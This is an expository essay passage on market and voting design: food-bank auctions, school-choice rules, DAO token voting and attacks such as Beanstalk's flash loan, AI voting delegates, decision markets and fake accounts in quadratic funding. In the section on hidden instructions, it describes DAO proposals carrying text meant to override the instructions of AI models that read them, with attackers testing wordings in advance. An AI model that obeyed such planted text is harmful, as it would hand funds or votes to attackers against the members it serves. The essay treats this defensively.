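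The 72% doesn't mean that small food banks were better bidders, because large ones often chose quality over quantity. But Altmann's *Choice by Design*, which modelled bids from 2014 to 2017 and simulated the old queue, reached a similar conclusion about who gained. It found that the new system was worth as much to food banks as 32.7% more food, and that about 88% of them were better off. It attributes 48% of the gain to offering many loads at once, so that food banks could compare them, and 36% to letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load.

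Nobody ran the same market with a continuous auction, so these results can't show how much the sealed bids helped. The system also has advantages that an open market lacks. Feeding America knows all its members, so none can get a second budget by opening a second account. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction today can wait for another load.

### How a strategic family could gain in Boston

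Boston used a different system for school places. Families paid nothing and submitted a ranked list of schools, and each school gave priority to children who lived nearby or had a sibling there. Under the rule economists call the Boston mechanism, each school first considered only the pupils who had ranked it first and admitted them in order of priority. These places were final. Schools with places left then considered pupils who had ranked them second, and so on.

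Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana, Ben and Cara all prefer North, then South, then East. Cara has the highest priority at North, and Ana has priority over Ben at South.

If all three families list their true order, Cara gets North in the first round. In the second, Ana gets South over Ben because she has priority there, and Ben goes to East. But if Ben's parents see that he has little chance at North and list South first, he is the only first-round applicant there and gets the place. Because Ana's family listed its true first choice, her application reaches South only in the second round, when the school is full, and she goes to East despite her priority.

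Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, under which schools accept pupils only provisionally until the end. A rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list, which compares them with everyone it is holding. If Ben's parents list South first, South holds his application until North rejects Ana and she applies to South. Ana has priority there, so South takes her and releases Ben. He ends up at East, as he would have if his parents had been honest.

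| Pupil | Boston rule, everyone honest | Boston rule, Ben lists South first | Deferred acceptance, with either list from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | South | East | South |
| Ben | East | South | East |
| Cara | North | North | North |

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, divide families into sincere ones, who list schools in their true order of preference, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best list given what everyone else submits. They call an outcome stable if no pupil would prefer a school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. They prove a general result about the Boston rule: the equilibria among sophisticated families are exactly the outcomes that would be stable if each sincere pupil had lower priority than every sophisticated pupil at all schools except the sincere pupil's first choice. Ana fell behind Ben at South in this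 way.

One equilibrium is at least as good for every pupil as any other, and it gives each sophisticated pupil a school at least as good as the one they would get under deferred acceptance. Worse equilibria can exist, but in simulations with Boston's data, the choice of equilibrium affected, on average, fewer than one of about 3,000 pupils.

If every family were sophisticated, the equilibria under the Boston rule would be the stable outcomes under the schools' real priorities. Deferred acceptance gives pupils the best of these outcomes when families list schools in their true order of preference. So even if every family had a perfect strategist, human or machine, they could do no better under the Boston rule than honest families do under deferred acceptance. As more families became sophisticated, each new one could only gain from the change, while those that were already sophisticated could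 only lose.

Boston had both kinds of family. A parents' group advised its roughly 180 members to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Meanwhile, nearly a fifth of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of these pupils got no place at any school on their list. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, by Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, found that many unassigned pupils could have got into one of their listed schools with a different strategy. The leader of the parents' group opposed the rule change, as one would expect from the theorem.

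The theorem is consistent with some sincere families gaining from the Boston rule, because a sincere pupil who ranks a school first can take a place from another sincere pupil who has higher priority but ranked it second. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large markets where schools put many pupils in the same priority class, many sincere pupils can prefer the Boston rule and many sophisticated ones can prefer deferred acceptance.

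### Why people still misreport

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils, so a family can do no better than to submit its true order of preference, even if it can predict every other list perfectly. Using computing power to predict what other families will do therefore gives a family no advantage. Researching the schools is still useful because it helps a family judge which ones it wants.

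Many people misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance, even though honesty is their best strategy. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, cite a review in which between 30% and 70% of participants reported honestly. Some fail to see that honesty is best, some distrust the rule, and some find it too complicated. In one experiment, people were honest more often under a modified version that is not strategy-proof (65–70%) than under the ordinary one (45–55%), so they evidently respond to something other than strategy-proofness.

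Language models seem to have less trouble with strategy-proof rules than people do. Hoshino and colleagues assigned preferences to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets with five applicants and five places, using instructions from the human experiment. The models reported these preferences truthfully substantially more often than people had. A strategy-proof rule can therefore leave programs with some structural advantage, because people may harm themselves by trying to outwit the rule.

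Li's obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are meant for this problem. In them, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Deferred acceptance with submitted lists doesn't meet this standard because, as far as Ben knows, an honest list could get him East and a list with South first could get him South. His parents have to compare the two lists case by case, holding the other families' lists fixed, to see that honesty is still best.

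They wouldn't need to do this if pupils drew lots and then chose in turn from the places left. When Ben's turn comes, he takes the school he likes best, and nothing else he could do would get him a better one. If pupils submit honest lists in advance and a computer makes the same choices for them, the result is the same, but it's harder for them to see that honesty is their best strategy. Hoshino and colleagues report that when people submitted lists, honesty rates were 60% in an experiment of Li's and 40% in another. Li found that people did better when they chose in turn.

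### What simple rules cost

Choosing in turn ignores priorities. If Ben draws the first turn and takes North, and Ana draws the second and takes South, Cara goes to East even though she had the best claim to North. In a large city, thousands of families would also have to be available when their turn came.

Deferred acceptance respects priorities but sometimes prevents swaps that would help pupils. Suppose Dan has a place at West and Eve has one at Hill, and each would prefer the other's school. If Finn also wants West and has priority over Eve there, the rule doesn't allow the swap, even though Finn would stay at a third school either way. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of pupils in New York could have had a school they ranked higher. The modified version in the experiment above avoids such losses, but it isn't strictly strategy-proof and it overrides some priorities.

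A ranked list also can't show how strongly a family prefers one school to another. A family that would move house for its first choice submits the same list as one that barely prefers it to the second. Under the Boston rule, a family could show a strong preference by taking a risk on a popular school. Food banks can show theirs far more precisely, by bidding 49 times as much for one load as for another, and Altmann's 36% is a rough measure of what this was worth to them.

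Simple rules can also look worse in official statistics. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that the Boston rule was popular because it gives the most pupils their reported first choice. In the example, when Ben's parents are strategic, two of the three pupils get their reported first choice under the Boston rule, compared with one under deferred acceptance. But one of those two is Ben, whose real first choice was North.

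Many collective decisions have no good strategy-proof rule. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a theorem, proved by Gibbard and Satterthwaite in the 1970s, that with three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on what people may prefer, the only strategy-proof rules make one participant a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to school assignment because each family is assumed to care only about its own child's place. That assumption can't be made about voters choosing among three budgets, who all have to live with the same result.

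### Whether AI agents make richer rules usable

Chen and colleagues argue that designers have kept trading rules simple largely because strategy takes people time and effort, and that learning agents make richer rules usable. In Feeding America's auctions, a food bank can't make one bid depend on another. If it has refrigerator space for one truckload, it must bid on only the milk or only the eggs, or risk winning both. It would do better if it could bid for "either, but not both". With 25 loads in a round, however, there are 300 possible pairs. No director has time to consider them all, but an agent that knew what was in the warehouse could. Similarly, an agent could help a family rank hundreds of schools based on the family's description of what it wants.

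The agent has to understand those wishes, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents traded books for 201 people. Agents misrepresenting what their users liked accounted for 85% of the shortfall from the best attainable result. People may also not want to hand over the task. Food banks could have had a Feeding America employee bid for them all year, but they chose to place their own bids.

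A larger difficulty is that some people will have better agents than others, and some will have none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents are "the sophisticated players" in a mixed market. If a richer rule rewards predicting other participants, families without a good agent would be in Ana's position. A bid for "either, but not both" carries less of this risk because it mainly describes what the food bank can use, although in a first-price auction someone still has to decide how much to offer. Under deferred acceptance, a weak agent may still rank the schools badly, but a neighbour's stronger agent can't gain an advantage through strategy.

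## Token voting and decision markets in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) can usually identify voters only by their wallets. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, that most DAOs therefore allocate votes by the number of tokens held, so duplicate accounts add none. A token also carries the same voting power whether a person or a program casts the ballot.

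A typical decision starts with a discussion on a public forum and perhaps an informal poll. Somebody with enough tokens then submits a formal proposal, which contains the code that will run if it passes. After a delay, the DAO records how many votes each wallet has, and voting stays open for several days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and the votes reach a minimum called the quorum. In many DAOs the code then runs automatically, often after a further wait, so a vote to pay a contractor $2 million sends the money from the treasury without anyone approving the payment separately.

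Blockchain organisations rarely check who is voting. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Twelve let any token holder vote, 34 require holders to register a wallet but not to identify themselves, and two check identities. One of those two, Goldfinch, has only 0.43% of its tokens registered to vote. Even an identity check wouldn't stop a verified owner from having a program vote for them.

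### What it costs to follow every vote

Token voting requires little speed, because votes stay open for days, but it requires a great deal of attention. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals needs 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about $5,000, while a program that costs one cent per proposal could read them all for $10. That many proposals is realistic. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, collected 3,383 from eight large DAOs, including 890 from the trading platform Balancer alone.

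In January 2026 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, wrote that when people have to make decisions every week, the excitement lasts about a month and then participation declines (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026).

Turnout in token votes is low. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 DAOs and found that recent votes in the typical DAO drew 4.3% of the token supply. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an earlier average of 6.3%, compared with 70–80% at traditional companies. Apathy is only part of the reason, because many absent holders keep their tokens on an exchange or have lent them out, and usually can't vote with them. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, Pahari and colleagues found more tokens on exchanges or lent out than registered to vote.

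Delegation saves holders time but concentrates power. In the typical DAO studied by Madhwal and colleagues, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes, the largest two had a majority and the largest ten had 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs with usable figures, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, although it would still need a majority of the votes cast. These figures count delegate accounts, and one person may control several. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) shows similar concentration in the ballots cast. Across 48 votes at the exchange Uniswap, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, and the largest two cast 65%.

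Low turnout makes it easier for a newcomer to gain power. If 4.3% of the token supply usually votes, a program that voted with another 5% on behalf of clients who had never voted could outvote all other voters combined. Large holders would probably start to vote once they noticed, but until then the program would decide every proposal, even if its choices were no better than those of the other voters.

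Some DAOs are trying to give active human delegates more voting power. The members of ENS, which runs a system of readable names for blockchain wallets, approved a three-month pilot from July 2026 that pays for moving votes from idle wallets to active delegates. avsa.eth, who proposed the pilot, argues in *Delegation Incentives Program* that ENS is safer when active delegates hold the voting power. This is probably true of ENS today. But if a DAO measures activity only by how often a delegate votes, software that votes on every proposal will always qualify as active.

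### The Beanstalk attack

Under some rules, speed can matter a great deal even in a vote. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a steady value. On 17 April 2022, an attacker targeted it using a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender needs no security and the borrower needs hardly any money.

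An attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to get roughly 80% of Beanstalk's votes. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately, so the attacker passed one that handed over the project's funds, then repaid the loan. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft at about $77 million. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million.

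No holder could have voted against the proposal in time, because no one else can act in the middle of a transaction. The attacker made a great deal of money from voting power held only for a moment. The advantage was structural and required no insight into what would be good for Beanstalk.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that Beanstalk's emergency rule required a 24-hour wait before a proposal could go through. But the wait came before the attacker had borrowed any votes, so the holders had little reason then to think the proposal could pass. A day's wait after the vote would have given them time to see that the proposal had passed and to stop it, if the rules had allowed anyone to do so.

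*The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that researchers warned Maker, a large lending project, in February 2020 that someone could use borrowed tokens to take it over. Maker introduced a 24-hour delay two weeks after the researchers' first message.

### Waiting periods, earlier records and vetoes

The simplest defence against flash loans is to count the tokens each wallet held at an earlier moment. A borrower who has to repay within the same transaction then never has any votes. However, honest holders who haven't delegated their tokens by that moment can't vote on the proposal either, even if it threatens their money. Feichtinger and colleagues found that several DAOs took this count just one block after a proposal appeared, or about 12 seconds on Ethereum. That delay defeats a flash loan but is far too short for a person to read the proposal and delegate their tokens.

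Counting tokens at an earlier point also doesn't stop someone who buys them with their own money. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project, proposed to take control of its remaining funds, voted in favour and sold the tokens, within ten hours. Voting was still open, so one of the founders had time to appeal for votes against the proposal, and it narrowly failed. Six days later, another account tried the same thing with more tokens. The only remaining defence was a rival proposal to lock the funds away permanently, which nobody really wanted. The second attacker eventually accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

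A DAO can make such purchases riskier by requiring voters to lock up their tokens, because attackers then can't sell before the price reacts to the attack. Pahari and colleagues found no attacks through bought votes at the DAOs in their study that had this rule. The rule is also meant to give power to committed members, but many people dislike locking up their money, which can be for up to four years at the exchange Curve. They hand their tokens to a company that does it for them, pays them a share of the profits and keeps the votes. One such company, Convex, has 53% of the votes at Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% at Balancer.

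Many DAOs also make approved proposals wait before they take effect, which can delay urgent fixes. In September 2021, members of Compound, a lending project, approved an upgrade with a bug that gave away tokens, and the correction had to go through the same slow procedure as any other proposal. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a wait doesn't prevent anything by itself. Somebody has to notice the problem and have the authority to cancel the decision.

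That authority usually belongs to a small committee. When somebody found a security flaw in Aave, another lending project, in November 2023, Aave used emergency powers to pause the affected markets quickly, and members voted on the recovery afterwards. A committee that can stop a bad decision can often stop a good one too. Its power is easier to justify if it can only pause things for a limited time and the members can replace it. After they were attacked, Beanstalk and Indexed Finance both kept their code under human control by putting a few people in charge of a shared wallet.

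These defences slow a vote down, which helps people who need a day to react. They don't reduce the number of proposals, and the extra stages can add work for members, who have to check the informal poll, the formal vote and the code waiting to run.

### Personal AI delegates

In February 2026, Buterin proposed addressing the attention problem by giving each member a personal language model that had learned from their writings, stated preferences and past decisions. According to Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*, the model would vote on routine matters itself and refer important or ambiguous ones to its owner. If it referred 20 proposals out of 1,000, the owner would spend less than seven hours on them, instead of 333 hours on all 1,000.

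A member who now delegates their votes to a stranger who holds 42% of the total could take them back without having to read every proposal. Buterin contrasts this with putting a single AI in charge. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes his warning that "AI becomes the government" is dystopian and would produce poor results while AI is weak and disastrous ones once it is strong.

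The saving depends on the model recognising which 20 proposals matter. An attacker would try to disguise a harmful proposal as routine, and a proposal containing an honest mistake would already look that way. Instead of relying on the model's judgement, a DAO could set fixed rules, for example requiring a person to approve any payment above $100,000 or any change to the voting system. Such rules would miss a bug in an ordinary upgrade, like Compound's.

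The foundation behind NEAR, another blockchain, has similar plans. It is developing "digital twins" that would learn members' preferences and vote for them, according to CoinCentral's *Near Foundation Unveils AI Delegates to Boost DAO Voting Participation*. Lane Rettig, a researcher there, said that critical decisions would still need people. NEAR's draft *AI Governance Product Roadmap* sets out a longer-term plan with three overlapping phases, in which agents first assist people, then stand in for them, and finally make their own decisions and coordinate the humans. A later version by Laing, also called *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, describes an agent that would appoint and remove committee members. Laing stresses that this agent would decide only who makes the decisions, but anyone with that power in a company would be one of its most influential people. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig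 (2025) spoke of building an "AI President" so that people could focus on other things.

Some projects already let programs vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders according to rules recorded on the blockchain in advance. *QOC DAO* (2025) goes further and describes a design in which AI agents represent different groups of stakeholders and their combined verdict becomes the organisation's decision without human review.

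### How a language model votes

The study by Capponi and colleagues is the largest comparison of a language model with human voters. Their agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, chose an option on each of 3,383 past proposals after reading its text, the forum discussion, the votes so far and the results of similar proposals. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

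The agent needed little judgement to agree with the result, because in the typical vote 99% of the voting power was on the winning side. Its figure also cannot be compared directly with the human one, which is an average over voters rather than proposals. Averaging the human votes by proposal, using the figures below, gives about 88%.

| Type of proposal | Number | Agent picked the winner | People picked the winner |
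|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

The agent did best where almost everybody agreed. In the 156 votes where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent picked the winner only 54% of the time. On average, 67% of voters in these close votes agreed with the agent, but they had only 45% of the voting power. It seems to have tended to side with the many small holders over the few large ones.

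Picking the winning option is also a poor test of whether a vote was wise, so Capponi and colleagues checked what happened to the token's price afterwards. On two-option proposals that called for a change, the price rose 45.9% of the time after the agent's choice and 45.7% of the time after the DAO's. They take this as a sign that the agent's choices made economic sense. But the agent and the DAO nearly always chose the same option, so the two figures could not have differed much, and both are slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

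The study shows that a cheap model can handle the easy votes, which are the majority. It doesn't test a personal delegate, because the agent was told to promote the organisation's long-term growth, not to vote as a particular member would. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o mini, but they would not necessarily agree with the large holders more often in close votes.

### Shared mistakes and hidden instructions

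A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow the same language model, which is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, even though each voter has become more accurate.

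Personal instructions would make the models' votes differ when their owners want different things. They would not help much on factual questions, such as whether a piece of code is safe, because models from the same company are likely to miss the same bug. But DAOs don't have 101 independent voters now. If two delegates have a majority, members using four different models might bring more independent judgement to a vote than those delegates do. The outcome would depend on how many models people used and how much the models differed.

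Proposals can also contain text meant to manipulate the models that read them. Buterin warned that if an AI distributes money, people will put "gimme all the money" and a phrase designed to override the AI's instructions wherever it might read them. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* reports that he preferred to let people contribute competing models, with human jurors to check them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that such attacks work when a system fails to separate the instructions it should trust from the text it should only read. It recommends an independent check before any risky action, to limit the harm a manipulated model can do.

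A sentence in a proposal that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy at once, whereas an attacker has to deceive or bribe human delegates one at a time. An attacker with access to the same model can also test different wordings on it before submitting the proposal.

Automatic voting would also change what a quorum shows. In 11 of the 54 DAOs in Madhwal and colleagues' study, the quorum was higher than the total number of votes that holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass. Trent McConaghy, the founder of a blockchain project, argued years ago that with AI delegates "we'd always get quorum" (quoted in ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?*). A quorum is supposed to show that enough members considered a proposal worth their time. If programs vote on everything, a DAO will reach its quorum even when no person has looked at the proposal.

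### Discussion and the secret ballot

DAO members also argue about proposals, and some critics fear they will stop if programs do the voting. Capponi and colleagues ran their agent twice on each proposal, once at the start of the vote and once near the end, when it could also see the discussion and the running totals. It changed its choice in only 4% of cases, so a member trying to win votes by argument would have had little effect on it.

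It isn't clear that argument has more effect on people at that stage. Most votes are nearly unanimous, which suggests that the real debate takes place earlier, while the author is still revising the proposal. Agents could take part in that debate. *House of Stake Updates*, a progress report from NEAR's governing body, lists joining discussions and voting autonomously among the possible functions of a planned assistant. But if members stop reading proposals because they no longer have to vote, fewer will have anything to say while a proposal can still change.

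*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply to Buterin on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people should cast their own votes and that encryption should keep those votes private. In its design, BeTrueCore, AI programs could read information but not vote, and nobody would see results until all the votes were in. Hiding the totals would stop people from joining the winning side, and secrecy would protect them from pressure by large token holders. Buterin agrees that privacy matters, so the two sides mainly disagree over whether a person or an AI program should fill in the ballot.

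BeTrueCore exists only as a design, and it wouldn't solve the attention problem, because every participant would have to make exactly seven decisions a day, or more than 2,500 a year. Secrecy would also make it harder to tell whether people had voted themselves. A member could ask a chatbot what to choose and type in the answer, just as traders in a market reserved for people could follow a program's advice.

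### Decision markets

A decision market replaces the vote on each proposal with trading. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the idea in 2000 under the name futarchy, summed it up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Members vote on a goal, and the organisation then adopts whichever option traders expect to serve it best. In blockchain organisations, the goal is usually a higher price for their own token.

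Suppose somebody proposes that a DAO spend $1 million on a new product. The DAO opens two markets in its token. Trades in the "pass" market count only if the DAO adopts the proposal, and trades in the "fail" market count only if it doesn't. Traders who expect the product to succeed buy in the pass market and push up the price there.

| | Average "pass" price | Average "fail" price | Decision | Trades cancelled |
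|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders expect the product to succeed | $10.80 | $10.00 | Adopt | All "fail" trades |
| Traders expect it to lose money | $9.60 | $10.00 | Reject | All "pass" trades |

When the DAO cancels a trade, both sides get back what they put in. A trader who pays $10.80 for a token in the pass market therefore risks money only if the DAO goes ahead with the product, which gives the trader a reason to consider what the token would be worth in that case.

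MetaDAO, an organisation on the blockchain Solana, has made decisions this way since November 2023. It compares prices averaged over several days and has required the pass price to exceed the fail price by a set margin. Offers from some well-known investors have failed under this system, including one from the investment firm Pantera Capital in early 2024 to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens. MetaDAO's record shows that a DAO can be run by decision markets, but not that the markets lead to good decisions, because nobody can observe what the token would have been worth under the rejected option.

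### When trading profits become power

Bots on Polymarket make money mainly by getting good prices, which has no effect on who wins an election. In a decision market, however, trades help to determine the result. If a program detects that the pass price is too high and sells, its owner makes money and the proposal becomes less likely to pass. The structural advantages of trading programs therefore give their owners influence over decisions as well as profit.

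As in Polymarket's five-minute contracts, averaging the price over time makes a brief push on it much less effective, so speed matters less. Attention still matters, because each proposal needs its own pair of markets, and a person with a day job can't watch dozens of them. A program that posts offers on both sides all day may earn a lot without favouring either option. Traders who can move the average price across the threshold control the decision, and in a quiet market this takes little money.

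Capital can matter more than either speed or attention. Suppose the product in the example is worthless, so the token would be worth only $9.60 if the proposal passed, but the contractor who would build it stands to make $200,000. The contractor offers to buy any number of tokens in the pass market at $10.10, which keeps the pass price above the fail price of $10.00. The contractor overpays by 50 cents for each token. If other traders sell it 100,000 tokens, it loses $50,000 on them and still makes a net profit of $150,000. The manipulation becomes unprofitable only if they sell it more than 400,000.

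The DAO is safe from such a contractor only if enough traders notice the false price and have the tokens to sell. Programs could help. Another ForkLog article reports Buterin's argument that decision markets work well in theory but have suffered in practice from limited human attention, and that language models remove this constraint. A thousand programs looking for mispriced proposals would make the contractor's plan much more expensive, but they would also make most of the trades that decide the DAO's policy.

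The pass price shows what traders expect the token to be worth if the proposal passes, which is not always the same as the proposal's effect. If a DAO tends to approve spending when the whole crypto market is rising, traders will pay more for tokens in the pass market even if the spending is useless, because they expect it to go ahead only in good times. Better traders would not solve this problem. Even a program that understood it would pay the higher price, because the token would be worth that much if the proposal passed.

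Defenders of decision markets reply that people remain in charge because they choose the goal. An owner who tells a factory manager to increase profits doesn't lose control by letting the manager choose the machines. This argument has some merit, and it is also a good answer to the complaint that members can't follow 1,000 proposals, since they would only have to agree on a goal once.

The reply is weaker when the goal is the token's price. That goal suits token holders, but a lending project also has borrowers who may own no tokens, and a proposal that overcharged them could raise the price. Members could choose a broader goal, such as the number of satisfied users, but somebody would have to measure it, and traders with money at stake would have a reason to influence the measurement. Members would also normally choose the goal by a token vote, which two delegates could decide in a typical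 DAO.

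## Quadratic funding and fake accounts

Token voting gives duplicate accounts no advantage, but quadratic funding can, because it deliberately gives weight to the number of people. A sponsor provides a pool of money, the public donates to the projects it likes, and the donations determine how the sponsor's money is divided. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project's total should be the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If the donations are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the total is

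*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

The donors have already paid part of this total, and the sponsor pays the rest, called the match. Four donations of $1 produce a total of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16, of which $12 is match. A single donation of $4 produces a total of $4, with no match.

### Why the formula uses square roots

Quadratic funding is meant for public goods, such as free software, that many people can use whether or not they pay. Suppose 100 people use a software library, and each would gain 5 cents from another dollar spent on it. Together they would gain $5, so the dollar would be well spent, but nobody gives a dollar to get 5 cents back.

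Under quadratic funding, if all 100 people have given the same amount, an extra cent from one of them raises the library's total by about a dollar. Each person therefore has a reason to give more as long as another dollar of spending is worth more than one cent to them. As the library improves, each further dollar becomes less useful. When it is worth exactly one cent to each person, it brings the 100 people a dollar of benefit in total, and spending more would be wasteful.

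This also works when people give different amounts. A donor stops giving when another donated dollar would bring them exactly a dollar of benefit. At that point, their benefit from another dollar of spending equals 1 divided by the amount that another donated dollar adds to the total. Spending is at the right level when all the donors' benefits from another dollar of spending add up to 1. If each donation *c* counts as *h*(*c*) and the total depends only on the sum of these counts, the benefits can add up to 1 for every set of donations only if 1/*h*′(*c*) is proportional to *h*(*c*), which makes *h* a square root. The total must then be the square of the sum, scaled so that a lone donor gets no match.

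The argument assumes that donors know what each project is worth to them, care only about their own benefit and act separately. It also assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires, that donors ignore what this costs, and that someone can tell people apart. The rule is not strategy-proof, because the best amount to give depends on what others give. A program could calculate that amount better than most people, but software's larger advantage comes from having many accounts.

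### What an extra account is worth

Suppose the owner of a project has $100 to donate to it and splits the money equally over several accounts.

| Accounts | Donation from each | Project's total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 2 | $50 | $200 | $100 |
| 10 | $10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

Each additional account adds another $100, as long as the sponsor can pay. The owner also gets the original $100 back, since it went to their own project.

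A real sponsor has a limited pool, so fake accounts take money from other projects. Suppose the pool is $10,000 and an honest project has 100 donors who give $1 each. If the owner above donates from one account, the honest project gets the whole pool. If the owner uses 100 accounts, both projects qualify for the same match, and each gets $5,000.

Buterin and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with limited money could pay each project a fraction of the quadratic total, plus the remaining fraction of the project's donations. If the sponsor pays one tenth of the quadratic total, they calculate that someone posing as 20 people would double their money. They leave out the nine tenths of the donations that the project also receives, which raises the return on $100 from $200 to $290.

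Quadratic funding favours a party that can easily produce accounts that look like different people, and software can run hundreds, each with its own wallet and history of donations. Speed hardly matters, because a funding round typically lasts about two weeks and a donation on the first day counts as much as one on the last.

Quadratic voting, which counts the square root of each voter's tokens or credits, is also vulnerable to fake accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* calculates that at the exchange Uniswap, an attacker using many wallets could match the usual voters' combined votes for about $75,000, roughly 1/4,000 of what it would cost if every token counted equally. From one wallet, the same money would buy only 0.38% of the votes needed. This assumes that no extra voters turn out to stop the attack.

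### Real people who coordinate

Two real people can also gain by cooperating. Suppose Ana and Ben each want to give $100 to a different project. If they donate separately, each project gets $100. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)² = $200, although neither person spends more. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that the same trade under quadratic voting raises each person's voting power by a factor of √2. An identity check would not stop this, because both people are who they say they are.

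Larger groups are harder to hold together. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project, collect $1 million under the one-tenth rule and share it equally, for a profit of $9,000 each. But a member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from contributing. If enough members reason this way, the scheme collapses. A hundred accounts run by one program don't have this problem, because the program controls all their money. Duplicate accounts are therefore more dangerous than the same number of dishonest people.

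Not all coordination between donors is an attempt to cheat. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding spends too much on a project when donors care about one another as well as themselves. Suppose one project would benefit two people, and another would benefit one person whose 98 friends donate to it out of loyalty. If everyone gives $1, the formula assigns the second project more than 99.9% of the pool, though it directly benefits fewer people.

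### Suspected fake accounts at Gitcoin

Most of the practical evidence comes from Gitcoin, an organisation that soon after the invention of quadratic funding began using it to support open-source software and other public goods. Foundations and companies supplied the matching pools, and Gitcoin scaled each project's match so that the total fitted the money available.

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives figures for four rounds in 2021 and 2022. People examined a random sample of accounts to estimate how many were fake. Human review, fixed rules and a machine-learning model were used together to choose which accounts to exclude from the matching calculation.

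| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | about 12% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 accounts were fake. By that estimate, even if it caught every fake, it excluded more than 6,000 genuine accounts, roughly one in six. Gitcoin had cut the number of human evaluations from 12,000 to 3,000 to save money, so its detection model had fewer examples to learn from and relied more on fixed rules. The excluded donors' money still reached the projects, but it no longer attracted matching funds.

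Gitcoin estimated that the exclusions kept $879,000 from being misallocated. It thought many of the fake accounts' operators were hoping for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens that a project may make to its early supporters, rather than trying to capture matching money. Someone who donated a dollar from each of 50 accounts might later receive 50 shares of the tokens. These donations distort the match as much as deliberate fraud does.

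Gitcoin also tried to keep fake accounts out at the start. Donors could link their accounts on services such as Google and GitHub. In round 14, this raised the weight of their donations in the matching formula from 50% to as much as 150%. Later rounds required a minimum score from Gitcoin Passport, a tool that combines several kinds of evidence that an account belongs to a real person.

The brief compares the two approaches using an example of 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If strict checks fully verify only 20 accounts and partly verify another 20, the other 60 have no say, including many real people. If everyone can take part and software later removes 15 accounts, two of them by mistake, 85 remain, seven of them fake. Gitcoin preferred the second approach because it excluded far fewer people. But under a quadratic rule, seven fake accounts can still take a lot of money, so the better choice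 also depends on the size of the pool and how much each account can claim.

### Discounting donors who behave alike

Another defence is to change the formula so that duplicate accounts attract less matching money. If two people give *a* and *b*, the project receives *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*), where the last term is the match. With more donors, every pair adds such a term. A sponsor can therefore reduce the match for pairs who seem connected, without deciding whether they are fake accounts, friends or conspirators.

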